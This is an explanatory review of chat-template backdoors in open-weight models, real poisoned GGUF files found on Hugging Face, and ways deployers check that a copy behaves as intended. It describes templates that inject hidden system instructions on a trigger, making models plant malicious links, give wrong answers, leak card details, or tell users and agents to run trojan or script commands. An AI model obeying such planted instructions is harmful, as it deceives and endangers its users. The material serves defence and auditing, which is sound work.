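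A filter on the model's replies could catch a link to a known malicious site, though it might miss an encoded link. A false date would be much harder to detect.

Two small demonstrations used working agents instead of benchmarks. In one, a shopping agent bought goods from a mock shop, and the altered template made it send a full set of invented card details to the researchers' server. Checkout activated the backdoor, so the user didn't need to type a particular phrase. In three runs where the agent only researched products, it sent nothing. In the other demonstration, an altered template made a coding agent produce a web page that leaked login credentials.

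OWASP (2026), a software-security organization that hosted a talk by Fogel and Omer Hofman of Fujitsu, describes a similar attack on a coding agent called opencode. While doing an ordinary task, the agent installed a software package that the attacker controlled. Such a package would run with the developer's permissions and could reach code that the developer publishes for others. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but they included too few runs to estimate how often one would work.

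### A second study: BadTemplate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, independently tested hidden template instructions on text classification, such as sorting news articles by topic or identifying spam. The instruction was to give a label chosen by the attacker if the text contained a trigger. They tested six open models on five datasets with two kinds of trigger and reported attack success rates of up to 100%.

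The results varied much more than that maximum suggests. With a one-word trigger, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label for nearly every triggered item on three datasets, but for only 35.6% of Amazon product reviews. Some rates that look moderate are no higher than an unattacked model's. On a test with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, an accurate classifier would label 50% as spam without any attack. For the same reason, Phi-3.5's rate of 47.0% on a two-label dataset of film reviews is not evidence that the attack worked.

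BadTemplate includes its instruction in every conversation and relies on the model to apply it only when the trigger appears. In Fogel and colleagues' attack, the template adds the instruction only when the trigger is present. BadTemplate is therefore not dormant in the same way. Its text always differs from the clean text and can affect requests that don't contain the trigger. Most models' ordinary accuracy barely changed, but Mistral Small's accuracy on the spam dataset fell from 77.3% to 51.8%.

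The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 as closed models. They could not change the template on the companies' servers, so they put the same hidden instruction in the system prompt, and all three models followed it at least 91% of the time. This shows that the models would obey such an instruction if it reached them, but it is not evidence that an outsider could insert one into the companies' services.

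### Whether better instruction-following increases the risk

Both studies suggest that a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more exposed to hidden ones. This is plausible because models are trained to obey the system turn, so a template backdoor doesn't have to trick them into ignoring their training. That training normally protects the operator, but it helps the attacker if the attacker writes the system text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to prioritise system messages over users' messages, and it planted all three kinds of link every time.

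A controlled comparison in BadTemplate supports part of this reasoning. Wang and colleagues put the same instruction in either the system turn or the user's turn of Llama 3.1 70B, and it generally worked better in the system turn. This suggests that the system turn's authority matters, but a test of one model can't show that models that follow instructions better are more vulnerable.

Fogel and colleagues base that claim on a comparison of success rates with scores on SORRY-Bench. They list five models with high scores, all of which planted links 92% to 100% of the time. The comparison includes no models with low scores, so it can't show a correlation. SORRY-Bench is also a poor measure of general instruction-following, because it tests whether models refuse 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics (Xie, Qi and colleagues, *SORRY-Bench*, 2024). A model could refuse all of them and still be bad at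 following ordinary instructions.

The accuracy experiment is somewhat better evidence because it includes models of different sizes from the same family. Larger models usually follow instructions better, and in three families they gave fewer correct answers when the backdoor was active.

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Accuracy when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 19.2%, 10.2%, 7.2%, 0.2% |
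| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 72 | 17.2%, 9.8%, 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 11.0%, 5.2%, 4.6% |

The pattern does not hold for every task. Qwen2.5 7B produced the encoded link every time, while the 72-billion-parameter version produced it 60% of the time. Qwen3 4B kept most of its accuracy when triggered but planted the visible link in every reply, so whether it followed a hidden instruction evidently depended on what the instruction asked for. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in knowledge and training, so comparing models by size alone can't identify the cause.

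Wang and colleagues base their version of the claim on the higher success rates of the three models they treated as closed. They did not measure instruction-following separately, and their open models provide a counterexample. With the single-word trigger, DeepSeek 7B gave the attacker's label for 78.8% of Amazon reviews and Llama 3.1 70B for 35.6%, although Llama was much more accurate on ordinary reviews (87.8% versus 62.7%).

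Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their results show correlation, not causation. A stronger test would be to train several copies of one model to different levels of instruction-following and then give them all the same altered template.

They also argue that the decisive factor is who controls the template, not whether the model is aligned. This is convincing for wrong answers and planted links, which safety training may not have taught the models to reject. It is less certain for dangerous requests, which training might make models better at resisting. Neither study measured whether an altered template makes models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

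### The template as a safety measure

An operator can also use the template to protect the model. Fogel and colleagues wrote a safety template that removes fake role markers from the user's message and labels the message as untrusted, which makes it harder for a user to pass off their text as a system instruction. The researchers tested the template with and without a short system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests.

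Seven models, one from each family, received 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless factual questions in each configuration. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each model refused.

| Model | Neither | System prompt only | Template only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
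| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi-3.1 mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

Using the system prompt and the template together raised refusals by 12.5% on average, according to the paper. The figures in the table show a rise of 12.3 percentage points, from 61.1% to 73.4%. The system prompt alone added about 6 points and the template alone about 8.

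Llama 3.1 70B refused fewer jailbreaks with both measures than with either one alone. The researchers don't explain this, but Litvak also found that adding a second warning could make an already cautious email agent less reliable. With 100 requests per configuration, a refusal rate near 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Many of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance, though the average gain over seven models is less likely to be.

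The models refused none of the harmless questions, except for one refusal by gpt-oss-20b. But these were simple factual questions, which are an easy test of false refusal. Llama 2 also rarely refused ordinary requests, but it often refused harmless ones that sounded dangerous. An operator who wanted to use the safety template would need to test it on requests like those. They should also check that it doesn't make ordinary answers worse, because it changes the format the model learned in training.

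A safety template can help an operator defend against users, but an attacker who distributes an altered copy can simply leave it out.

### How the platforms responded

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025, before making it public. Hugging Face asked for more information and replied on 13 June that this was a matter of how its pages display templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the report in future designs. Pillar contacted LM Studio on 20 June, and the company replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing ones they trust.

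Both replies are defensible, since a platform can't always tell whether an instruction in a template is malicious. But users can't properly review a model if the page shows a template from a different file. Hugging Face could fix that without judging anyone's intentions, for example by displaying a notice when the templates in a repository differ.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, and the files passed every automated check without a warning. The researchers then removed them. Wang and colleagues also found that the platform's checks missed their altered templates. The scanners look mainly for malicious code, and these templates contained only instructions to the model.

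According to OWASP, Fogel and Hofman have since proposed adding chat templates to CycloneDX, a standard for listing a model's components, so that developers could sign them. Users could then confirm that a template came from the developer, but only if developers signed their templates and engines checked the signatures.

In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported the discovery of real malicious models, some with altered templates. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but one of the files was still available through Ollama that day, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

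## Poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face: none found in January 2026, five in November

After Pillar Security showed that a chat template could carry hidden instructions, two people searched Hugging Face for evidence that anyone was using the method against real users. In January 2026, Hodgkinson's survey for Splunk found no malicious templates. On 26 November, Düzgün, who publishes through a security project called Malspark, found five malicious models from two accounts.

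### The January survey

The 156,838 GGUF models that Hodgkinson counted consisted of about 219,000 files, many of them several gigabytes in size. Because a GGUF file stores its metadata, including the chat template, before the weights, Hodgkinson's program requested only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file. For 156,000 files that is about 3 terabytes. The GGUF repositories in the November scan held 2.56 petabytes of weights, roughly 800 times as much.

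Most files share their template with many others. Removing duplicates reduced the metadata from about 156,000 files to around 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting.

Hodgkinson looked mainly for mismatches between the template that a repository displayed and the one inside the GGUF file, especially undisclosed instructions in the embedded template. The mismatches were generally differences of style or structure, often because the publisher was targeting a different engine. The few special templates for tool use matched a documented format. Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was "plausible but currently unexploited".

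The survey could have missed some poisoned files. It counted 219,000 files but analysed only about as many as there were repositories. If it covered one file from each repository, it would have missed an altered template in a second file, the arrangement Fogel demonstrated in 2025. The article also doesn't explain how the comparison treated nearly identical templates, which matters because the backdoors Fogel and colleagues built added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. A program that reads only the start of a file can't find anything hidden at the end.

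Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates. This figure is more comparable to Hodgkinson's 1,200 distinct records than to the 50, which were a shortlist for a person to read. Growth explains little of the remaining difference, since the number of repositories had risen by only about 15%. The number of files was about eight times as high (1.8 million against 219,000), so the two studies must have counted files differently. Fogel and colleagues don't describe their method, but they would have found more variants if they read every file in each repository.

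| Survey | GGUF repositories | Templates | Malicious models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 | about 50 shortlisted | 0 |
| Fogel and colleagues, April 2026 | about 180,000 | 3,130 distinct | no search reported |
| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | 226,310 | 572,184 analysed | 5 |

The November figure evidently includes many copies of the same templates.

### The November scan and the two campaigns

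Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a summary on a Japanese site about locally run models, describes the method. Like Hodgkinson, Düzgün requested only parts of each GGUF file, but read the end as well as the beginning. Düzgün's program analysed the templates without running them. Düzgün then reviewed the suspicious repositories by hand and excluded security tests and research samples, leaving five repositories.

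Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. They were versions of existing models advertised as uncensored, meaning that someone had weakened or removed their refusals. The attacker had added a Windows program to the end of each file. Engines such as llama.cpp load only the parts of a GGUF file that are listed in the file's opening section, so they skipped the program and the models worked normally. Safetensors would have prevented this, because its loader rejects any file that contains more than the weights the file declares.

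The hidden program was a trojan that could steal saved passwords, control the computer remotely and mine cryptocurrency. The attacker used the chat template to tell the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Loading the model alone did not start the trojan.

The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, held identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and targeted people who work in computer security. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

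Düzgün notes that timdedid's method follows the pattern that Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. The attack works only if a model with just 1.7 billion parameters obeys the hidden instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. In the laboratory tests, even models larger than this one often failed to carry out hidden instructions, so timdedid's attack would probably have failed fairly often.

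Mir2k's attack was much easier to notice than the laboratory backdoors, which changed nothing until a particular phrase appeared. The altered Mir2k models put an unexplained command at the top of every answer, so a single test question would have revealed the attack. The attacker apparently counted on some users trusting the model enough to follow its instructions.

### A template that changed after upload

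Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with their original templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the attacker changed them twice that day, about nine hours apart. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program at the end of a model file with a template switched on days later.

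Because of the delay, a check made only at first download would miss the malicious template. A company's reviewer who read the template of one of these models on 25 November would have found it harmless and correctly approved the repository. A colleague who downloaded the same model by name two days later would have received a malicious template. The approval would have covered only the version the reviewer read, because downloading by name fetches whatever files the owner currently keeps in the repository.

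ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that people who kept the earlier file had the trojan on their disks but not the malicious template that triggered it. A tool that compared the file's length with the length of the data it declared would have detected the extra material from the first day, before the attacker changed the template.

The attacker also seems to have been preparing for later attacks. On 22 November the account created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected companies to release, such as Qwen4. If one of those models had come out, the attacker would already have had a plausible-looking page for it.

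### How common the attack is

Five of the 226,310 GGUF repositories contained malicious models, or about one in 45,000, but the risk to a particular user depends on what they download. All five repositories advertised uncensored models or similar variants. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Five in 6,500 would be one in 1,300, though this comparison is rough because the two counts are four months apart and the labelled models are not all GGUF files. These models usually come from someone other than the original developer, so a user has to trust whoever modified them.

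The rise from none to five is weak evidence of a trend, partly because the five malicious models came from only two accounts. If such accounts had been as common in January as in November, Hodgkinson's 156,838 repositories would have included models from about 1.4 of them on average, with about a 25% chance of including none. Treating the five models as independent instead gives an average of about 3.5 models and about a 3% chance of none. The two surveys also used different methods, so even a larger difference would be hard to interpret.

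Both surveys could have undercounted, because each recorded only what was online at the time. All five models had appeared within the week before Düzgün's scan. A malicious repository that stays up for seven days has only about a 2% chance of being online on the day of an annual survey. On 24 November, an AI agent uploaded credential-stealing models, one of which had malicious code in its template. Hugging Face disabled them the same day, ThreatRoundup reported, so they were gone before Düzgün's scan.

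Poisoned templates were also a very small part of the abuse on the platform. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a weekly report from the security company Reput.io, covers Düzgün's finding alongside JFrog's discovery of 3,501 malicious Spaces, which are small web apps hosted by Hugging Face. The Spaces advertised cheats for computer games and led visitors through several pages to software that stole their passwords.

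### Downloads and victims

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,946 of Mir2k's two. Düzgün acknowledges in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, although the headline refers to "2400+ victims". One person may download a model several times, and automated systems download models too.

Downloading a model also did no harm by itself. Mir2k's users had to be on Windows and run the command, and timdedid's needed an agent that could run commands. Some of Mir2k's downloads came too early to include the malicious template. Local Model Watch gives a total of 1,502 downloads for the five models at the time of the 26 November scan, and Mir2k accounted for nearly all of the next day's increase. About half of that account's 1,946 downloads must therefore have happened by the time of the scan, many of them probably before the templates changed.

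Faisal reports that total downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November. The case was public by then, so some of the later downloads may have come from researchers and curious readers. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected, as Cornelißen, who criticized the headline figure, also points out.

For comparison, the password-stealing repository that reached Hugging Face's trending list in May had more than 80 times as many downloads. It imitated a real OpenAI release, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026).

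### How well other people have confirmed the finding

One researcher did the scan, and most of the coverage repeats the findings. Local Model Watch labelled the story unconfirmed on 29 November because Hugging Face had not officially confirmed it.

Some independent evidence supports Düzgün's account. Cornelißen queried Hugging Face directly and verified that it had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen also found one of timdedid's models in Ollama's public library and compared its hash, a number calculated from a file's contents that identifies the file, with the one Düzgün had published. The hashes matched, so the malicious file that Düzgün described was in circulation.

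These checks make it very likely that the models existed and that Hugging Face found something wrong with them. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the report. Düzgün's account of what the trojan can do comes from examining its code, not from observing an infected computer. The checks also don't test whether the scan found every malicious template. Someone else would have to repeat the scan to test that, which should be feasible because Düzgün open-sourced the detection tool, but the repositories have since changed.

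### What the platforms did

The five models were still online when Düzgün published the report on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaking its content policy, according to Faisal. Disabling a repository stops new downloads from it but doesn't remove copies already on people's computers or on other platforms.

Ollama's library still offered the timdedid model on 29 November, when its page showed 173 downloads. Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove it from Ollama, which keeps its own copies. Platforms could easily use hashes to warn each other about identical files, though an attacker could avoid a match by changing the file slightly.

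None of the coverage up to 2 December mentions a new check for hidden instructions in templates on either platform. Hugging Face's existing scans had evidently not stopped these models, and in Düzgün's tests antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. Cornelißen adds that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files below a certain size, which many useful models exceed. In 2025 Hugging Face had treated the template problem as an issue with how its pages display files. That position is harder to defend after a real attack, although the company did not have to revise it to remove the models under its content policy.

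Individual developers have also built tools. A month before the scan, *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) described a scanner for chat templates. Düzgün's tool checks both the template and the structure of the file.

Local Model Watch reports that Düzgün also wants model platforms and engines to reject GGUF files that contain unnecessary data after the weights. A platform could automate this check with few difficult judgments, and the check would have blocked both of Mir2k's uploads on the first day. It would not have blocked timdedid's models, whose attack was in the wording of the template. To catch those, a platform would have to judge the template's instructions.

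## How a deployer can check that a copy behaves as intended

An operator can compare a copy of a model with the developer's version by checking the files, the prompt that reaches the model, the settings and the replies.

| Check | What a match shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A known publisher released exactly these files | Faults or hidden instructions that the publisher put there |
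| Prompt | The model receives the intended text in the tested conversations | Altered weights, wrong settings, missing filters |
| Settings | The running system uses the intended values | Differences in how engines do the calculations |
| Behaviour | Replies to the test prompts are statistically similar | Anything the test prompts don't bring out |

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can do all four checks. A host's customers usually see only the replies and the number of tokens, so they must rely on the last one and on what the host discloses.

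### Files: versions, hashes and signatures

The owner of a repository can change its files at any time, as one attacker did in November 2026. An operator can avoid such changes by recording the identifier of the version they reviewed and always downloading that version.

An operator can check individual files by comparing their hashes with the ones the developer published. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing even one character produces a completely different number. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. A GGUF file contains the chat template, so its hash covers the template too. In a repository with separate files, the operator has to hash the small files as well as the weights, because the template can differ even when the weights match.

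A hash on the download page gives little protection against someone who controls the page, since they can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature solves this problem because the developer signs the file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists each file with its hash and signs the list. The list can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a signing system that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

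### Who signs models, and what the signatures cover

Some large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but describes the feature as experimental. Red Hat documents how to verify its signature on a packaged Granite model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs a model when its author uploads it.

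These signatures should generally cover the chat template. NVIDIA's signatures include the configuration and tokenizer files, where developers normally keep the template. IBM tells users not to add, remove or modify any file before verifying the model, and its verification command skips only version-control files. But the signer decides which files to include, so an operator should check that the template is among the signed files.

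The converted files that most people run locally rarely have this protection. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or records of how they were built.

A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. An attacker can sign a poisoned model under their own name, so the operator has to check who signed it as well as whether the signature is valid. IBM's instructions specify which signer identity to expect. A signature also can't prevent a developer's own mistakes or unannounced changes. If Meta had signed the Llama 3.1 update that added two date lines, the signature would have been valid.

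A bill of materials lists a model's components and their origins, usually in a standard format such as CycloneDX or SPDX, and can help an operator trace where the model came from. In a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that these formats record a model's history without cryptographic proof that the record is true.

A deployer can't compare a copy with its original without knowing which model it derives from, and this information is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a named base model for only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Some of the others are originals with no base model to name, so the share with missing information is lower than 70.4%.

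### Quantized copies

A developer's signature on full-precision weights does not cover a quantized copy that someone else makes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained suitable files. They asked whether an outsider could rebuild a file exactly from the information its publisher had recorded.

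None of the 198 repositories met this standard, because none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor. The GGUF format has no field for it. The original weights and any calibration data used to guide the quantization were available for 148 of the repositories. By comparison, outsiders can rebuild over 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files.

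The GGUF files can sometimes be reproduced, though. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. They also needed to know whether the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into a single step, which changes the rounding, and, for some models, how the publisher had quantized each part. With both details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on arm64.

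They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. llama.cpp doesn't use this setting by default, but checking a converter's work would be much easier if it did.

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, including the template, so that anyone can repeat the conversion. An exact match between the rebuilt file and the converter's file would show that the converter had quantized the listed weights honestly, but not that the template came from the developer. If the converter listed a poisoned template, both files would contain it and the check would succeed. The operator still has to compare the template with the developer's original.

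### Comparing the template with the original

Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this comparison. It extracts the main chat template from two GGUF files and compares their hashes. If the hashes differ, the tool shows which lines were added or removed and calculates how similar the templates are. A company can run it automatically and block any model whose template has changed. If the developer publishes the template as a separate text file, an ordinary text-comparison program can make the same comparison.

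A template with a backdoor can still get a high similarity score. Adding ten lines to a 200-line template leaves the two versions about 98% similar if the lines are of similar length, and a backdoor can fit in fewer than ten lines. The operator therefore has to read the lines that changed. Some GGUF files contain more than one template. Hodgkinson found separate ones for tool use and for the beginning of the reply, so the comparison should include every template in the file.

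The main drawback is false alarms, because companies also edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own system prompt or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues conclude that flagging every difference would be impractical at scale. In the September 2026 survey by *ggufdoctor*'s developer, 14.1% of the converted models produced different text from the original. If the same share applied to all 226,310 GGUF repositories in Düzgün's November scan, about 32,000 would differ. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, so a platform would have to review more than 6,000 differences for each one. This estimate is rough because the survey covered popular repositories.

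An operator with three or four models can check altered templates much more easily than a platform can. Reading ten changed lines takes a few minutes, and the operator can save the approved template's hash and review the template again only if the hash changes. False alarms are therefore a weak reason for operators to skip the comparison, even though they are a good reason for platforms not to block every altered template.

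Platforms could instead scan for features typical of a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that check the user's message for specific text and then add instructions to the system turn. If the added text claimed special authority or contained a web address, the scanner would treat that as stronger evidence of a backdoor. They write that this would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they don't report how many ordinary templates it would flag by mistake.

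They also acknowledge that an attacker who expects such a scan can get around it. The scanner checks the template's structure, but the danger comes from the meaning of the added instruction. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than an exact match with the developer's template.

### Comparing the tokens

Even when a copy's template matches the developer's, the prompt may differ because the engine may not use the template as intended. Ollama sometimes substitutes its own template, and vLLM once silently dropped a setting that Kimi K2's template needed. An operator can detect these problems by running a fixed set of conversations through both the deployed engine and the developer's tokenizer and template, then comparing the token IDs. The IDs should match exactly, because nothing at this stage is random.

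Token numbers also reveal errors that are invisible in the text, such as a role marker that the tokenizer has split into ordinary characters.

The test conversations should cover the cases that templates handle differently, including multiple turns, tool calls, empty messages, different reasoning settings, and the presence or absence of a system message. Four of the mismatches in the *ggufdoctor* survey appeared only when the conversation used tools. The operator also has to keep the date constant, because some templates insert the current date.

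This comparison misses a template backdoor if none of the test conversations contains the trigger. Comparing the templates line by line reveals the backdoor's extra condition even if nobody knows the trigger, but it doesn't show what the engine does with the template, so an operator needs both comparisons.

A host's customers often can't see the tokens, but they may see the host's token count. This count can reveal added text, as it did for DigitalOcean, but not a change that leaves the number of tokens the same.

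### Recording the settings

The operator should record settings from the running system, because a published file may not match them. xAI's public copy of Grok's system prompt, for example, differed from the one Grok received in July 2025. A useful record includes the full system prompt, the sampling values after all defaults are applied, the precision of the weights, the inference engine and its version, and any filters on messages or replies.

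The engine matters more than most published evaluations suggest. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open-weight models on five engines and on Hugging Face's Transformers library, keeping each model's weights, the hardware and the sampling settings the same. The chat template was applied outside the engine so that templates could not explain any differences.

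A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, solving 78.5% of the problems in a maths benchmark with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Most gaps were much smaller, and for three of the five models the maths scores differed by less than half a point.

Pape and colleagues trace the differences to two main causes. Some engines adjust token scores by default, which an operator can correct. Optimizations that speed up engines also slightly change the results of calculations, and these effects are harder to remove. The researchers analysed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that the papers rarely named the engine, so an operator who wants to reproduce a published safety score often doesn't know which engine was used.

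Even a developer's own service may use settings that customers don't expect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one developer's service applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. Anyone who compared other hosts with that service would measure the effect of the penalty as well as differences in the model.

Filters need a separate test. If possible, the operator should send the same harmful requests with the filter on and off.

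### Comparing replies with a reference copy

OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss and Moonshot's verifier for Kimi compare hosts on accuracy and tool use. A more general approach is to compare the wording of the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test in which the tester sends the same prompts several times to a host and to a trusted copy, then checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model with the same settings.

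The test first measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. It then combines three averages:

D = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

S is the average similarity between two replies, one from each source in brackets. Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, as do two host replies, while a reference reply and a host reply match at 9. D is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the host and the reference produced the same distribution of replies, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

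To check whether a D of 6 is larger than chance would explain, the tester can pool the two sets of replies, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate D. If the original D is larger than 95% of these values, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for quantized or watermarked copies. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full precision. It detected a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3 8B more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the test prompts.

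Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. At the test's false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 0.3 false alarms would be expected among 31 services. Each audit cost less than $1. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

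Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming benchmark, the size of the difference was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy.

Passing the test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer companies' models. The paper warns that the test covers only the sampled prompts and can't certify that a service is faithful. An operator who cares about refusals therefore has to include harmful requests among the prompts, because two copies can write similar encyclopedia paragraphs and still refuse at different rates.

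### Later audits: honest differences and partial substitution

A host could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard to detect from replies alone, especially if the host treats an auditor's requests differently from other customers'.

Honest hosts also differ in temperature, penalties and default system prompts. Mei and colleagues tested whether Model Equality Testing still works when it has to tolerate these differences, by setting the alarm threshold high enough to accept 16 to 18 honest configurations. With 200 requests, this adapted test never detected a host that sent 10% of requests to another model. A separate check, with 10 replies to each prompt as in the original method, also never detected either of the two substitutes tested. Mei and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their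 result illustrates a trade-off, because a test that accepts more legitimate variation will miss more faults.

Their own method, API-TAIL, looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs each reply through a local copy of the model and calculates how surprising its tokens are:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens count for more. The method first adjusts the temperature in its calculations to bring the average z as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, which tend to shift all the replies together. The method then counts the replies with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. For 200 replies, the limit is between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length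 of the replies.

In simulated audits of 26 ordinary honest services, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Substitutions between closely related models were harder to detect. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time.

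One host added its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. These are correct detections for an operator who wants the same packaging as the developer, but false alarms for someone who only wants to know whether the host swapped the model. API-TAIL doesn't catch every added prompt. It flagged another host, which added a system prompt and also used 4-bit weights, in only 0.4% of audits with short replies and 52.5% with longer ones.

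*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter test for cases where the host and the tester can use the same random seed. The tester runs the host's reply through a trusted copy and checks which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match when the host runs the model correctly. The few mismatches usually involve tokens with nearly equal scores, so the test measures the gap between the two tokens' scores. With 300 tokens of output, it distinguished 4-bit copies from correct ones almost perfectly.

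At temperature 0, the test doesn't need a shared seed, so anyone with the weights can use it on a public host. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, which is what SiliconFlow advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

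The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama template format with an older system prompt. They think this probably explains much of the difference, but they did not measure how much. An operator could find out by repeating the comparison with the older template on the reference copy. If the difference disappeared, the template would be the cause; otherwise, the operator would have to look at the weights or the engine.

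### How many prompts a refusal test needs

An operator who mainly wants to know whether a copy refuses dangerous requests can compare refusal rates directly. Suppose the reference copy refuses 95% of a set of harmful prompts and the deployed copy refuses 91%. A standard way to test whether the gap could be due to chance is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, p is their average, and n is the number of prompts sent to each copy. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

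| Prompts per copy | Refusals | z | 95% confidence interval for the gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 and 91 | 1.1 | −3 to 11 points | about 20% |
| 500 | 475 and 455 | 2.5 | 1 to 7 points | about 70% |

With 100 prompts, the result is not significant, but that doesn't mean the copies are equally safe, because the deployed copy could plausibly refuse 11 percentage points less often. With 500 prompts, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, an operator would need about 640 prompts per copy.

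Sending the same prompts to both copies can make the test more sensitive, because the operator can look only at the prompts on which the copies disagree. Suppose that in the test with 500 prompts, the deployed copy answers 24 prompts that the reference copy refuses and refuses 4 that the reference copy answers. The gap is still 20 refusals, but the paired calculation gives z = (24 − 4) / √(24 + 4), or about 3.8.

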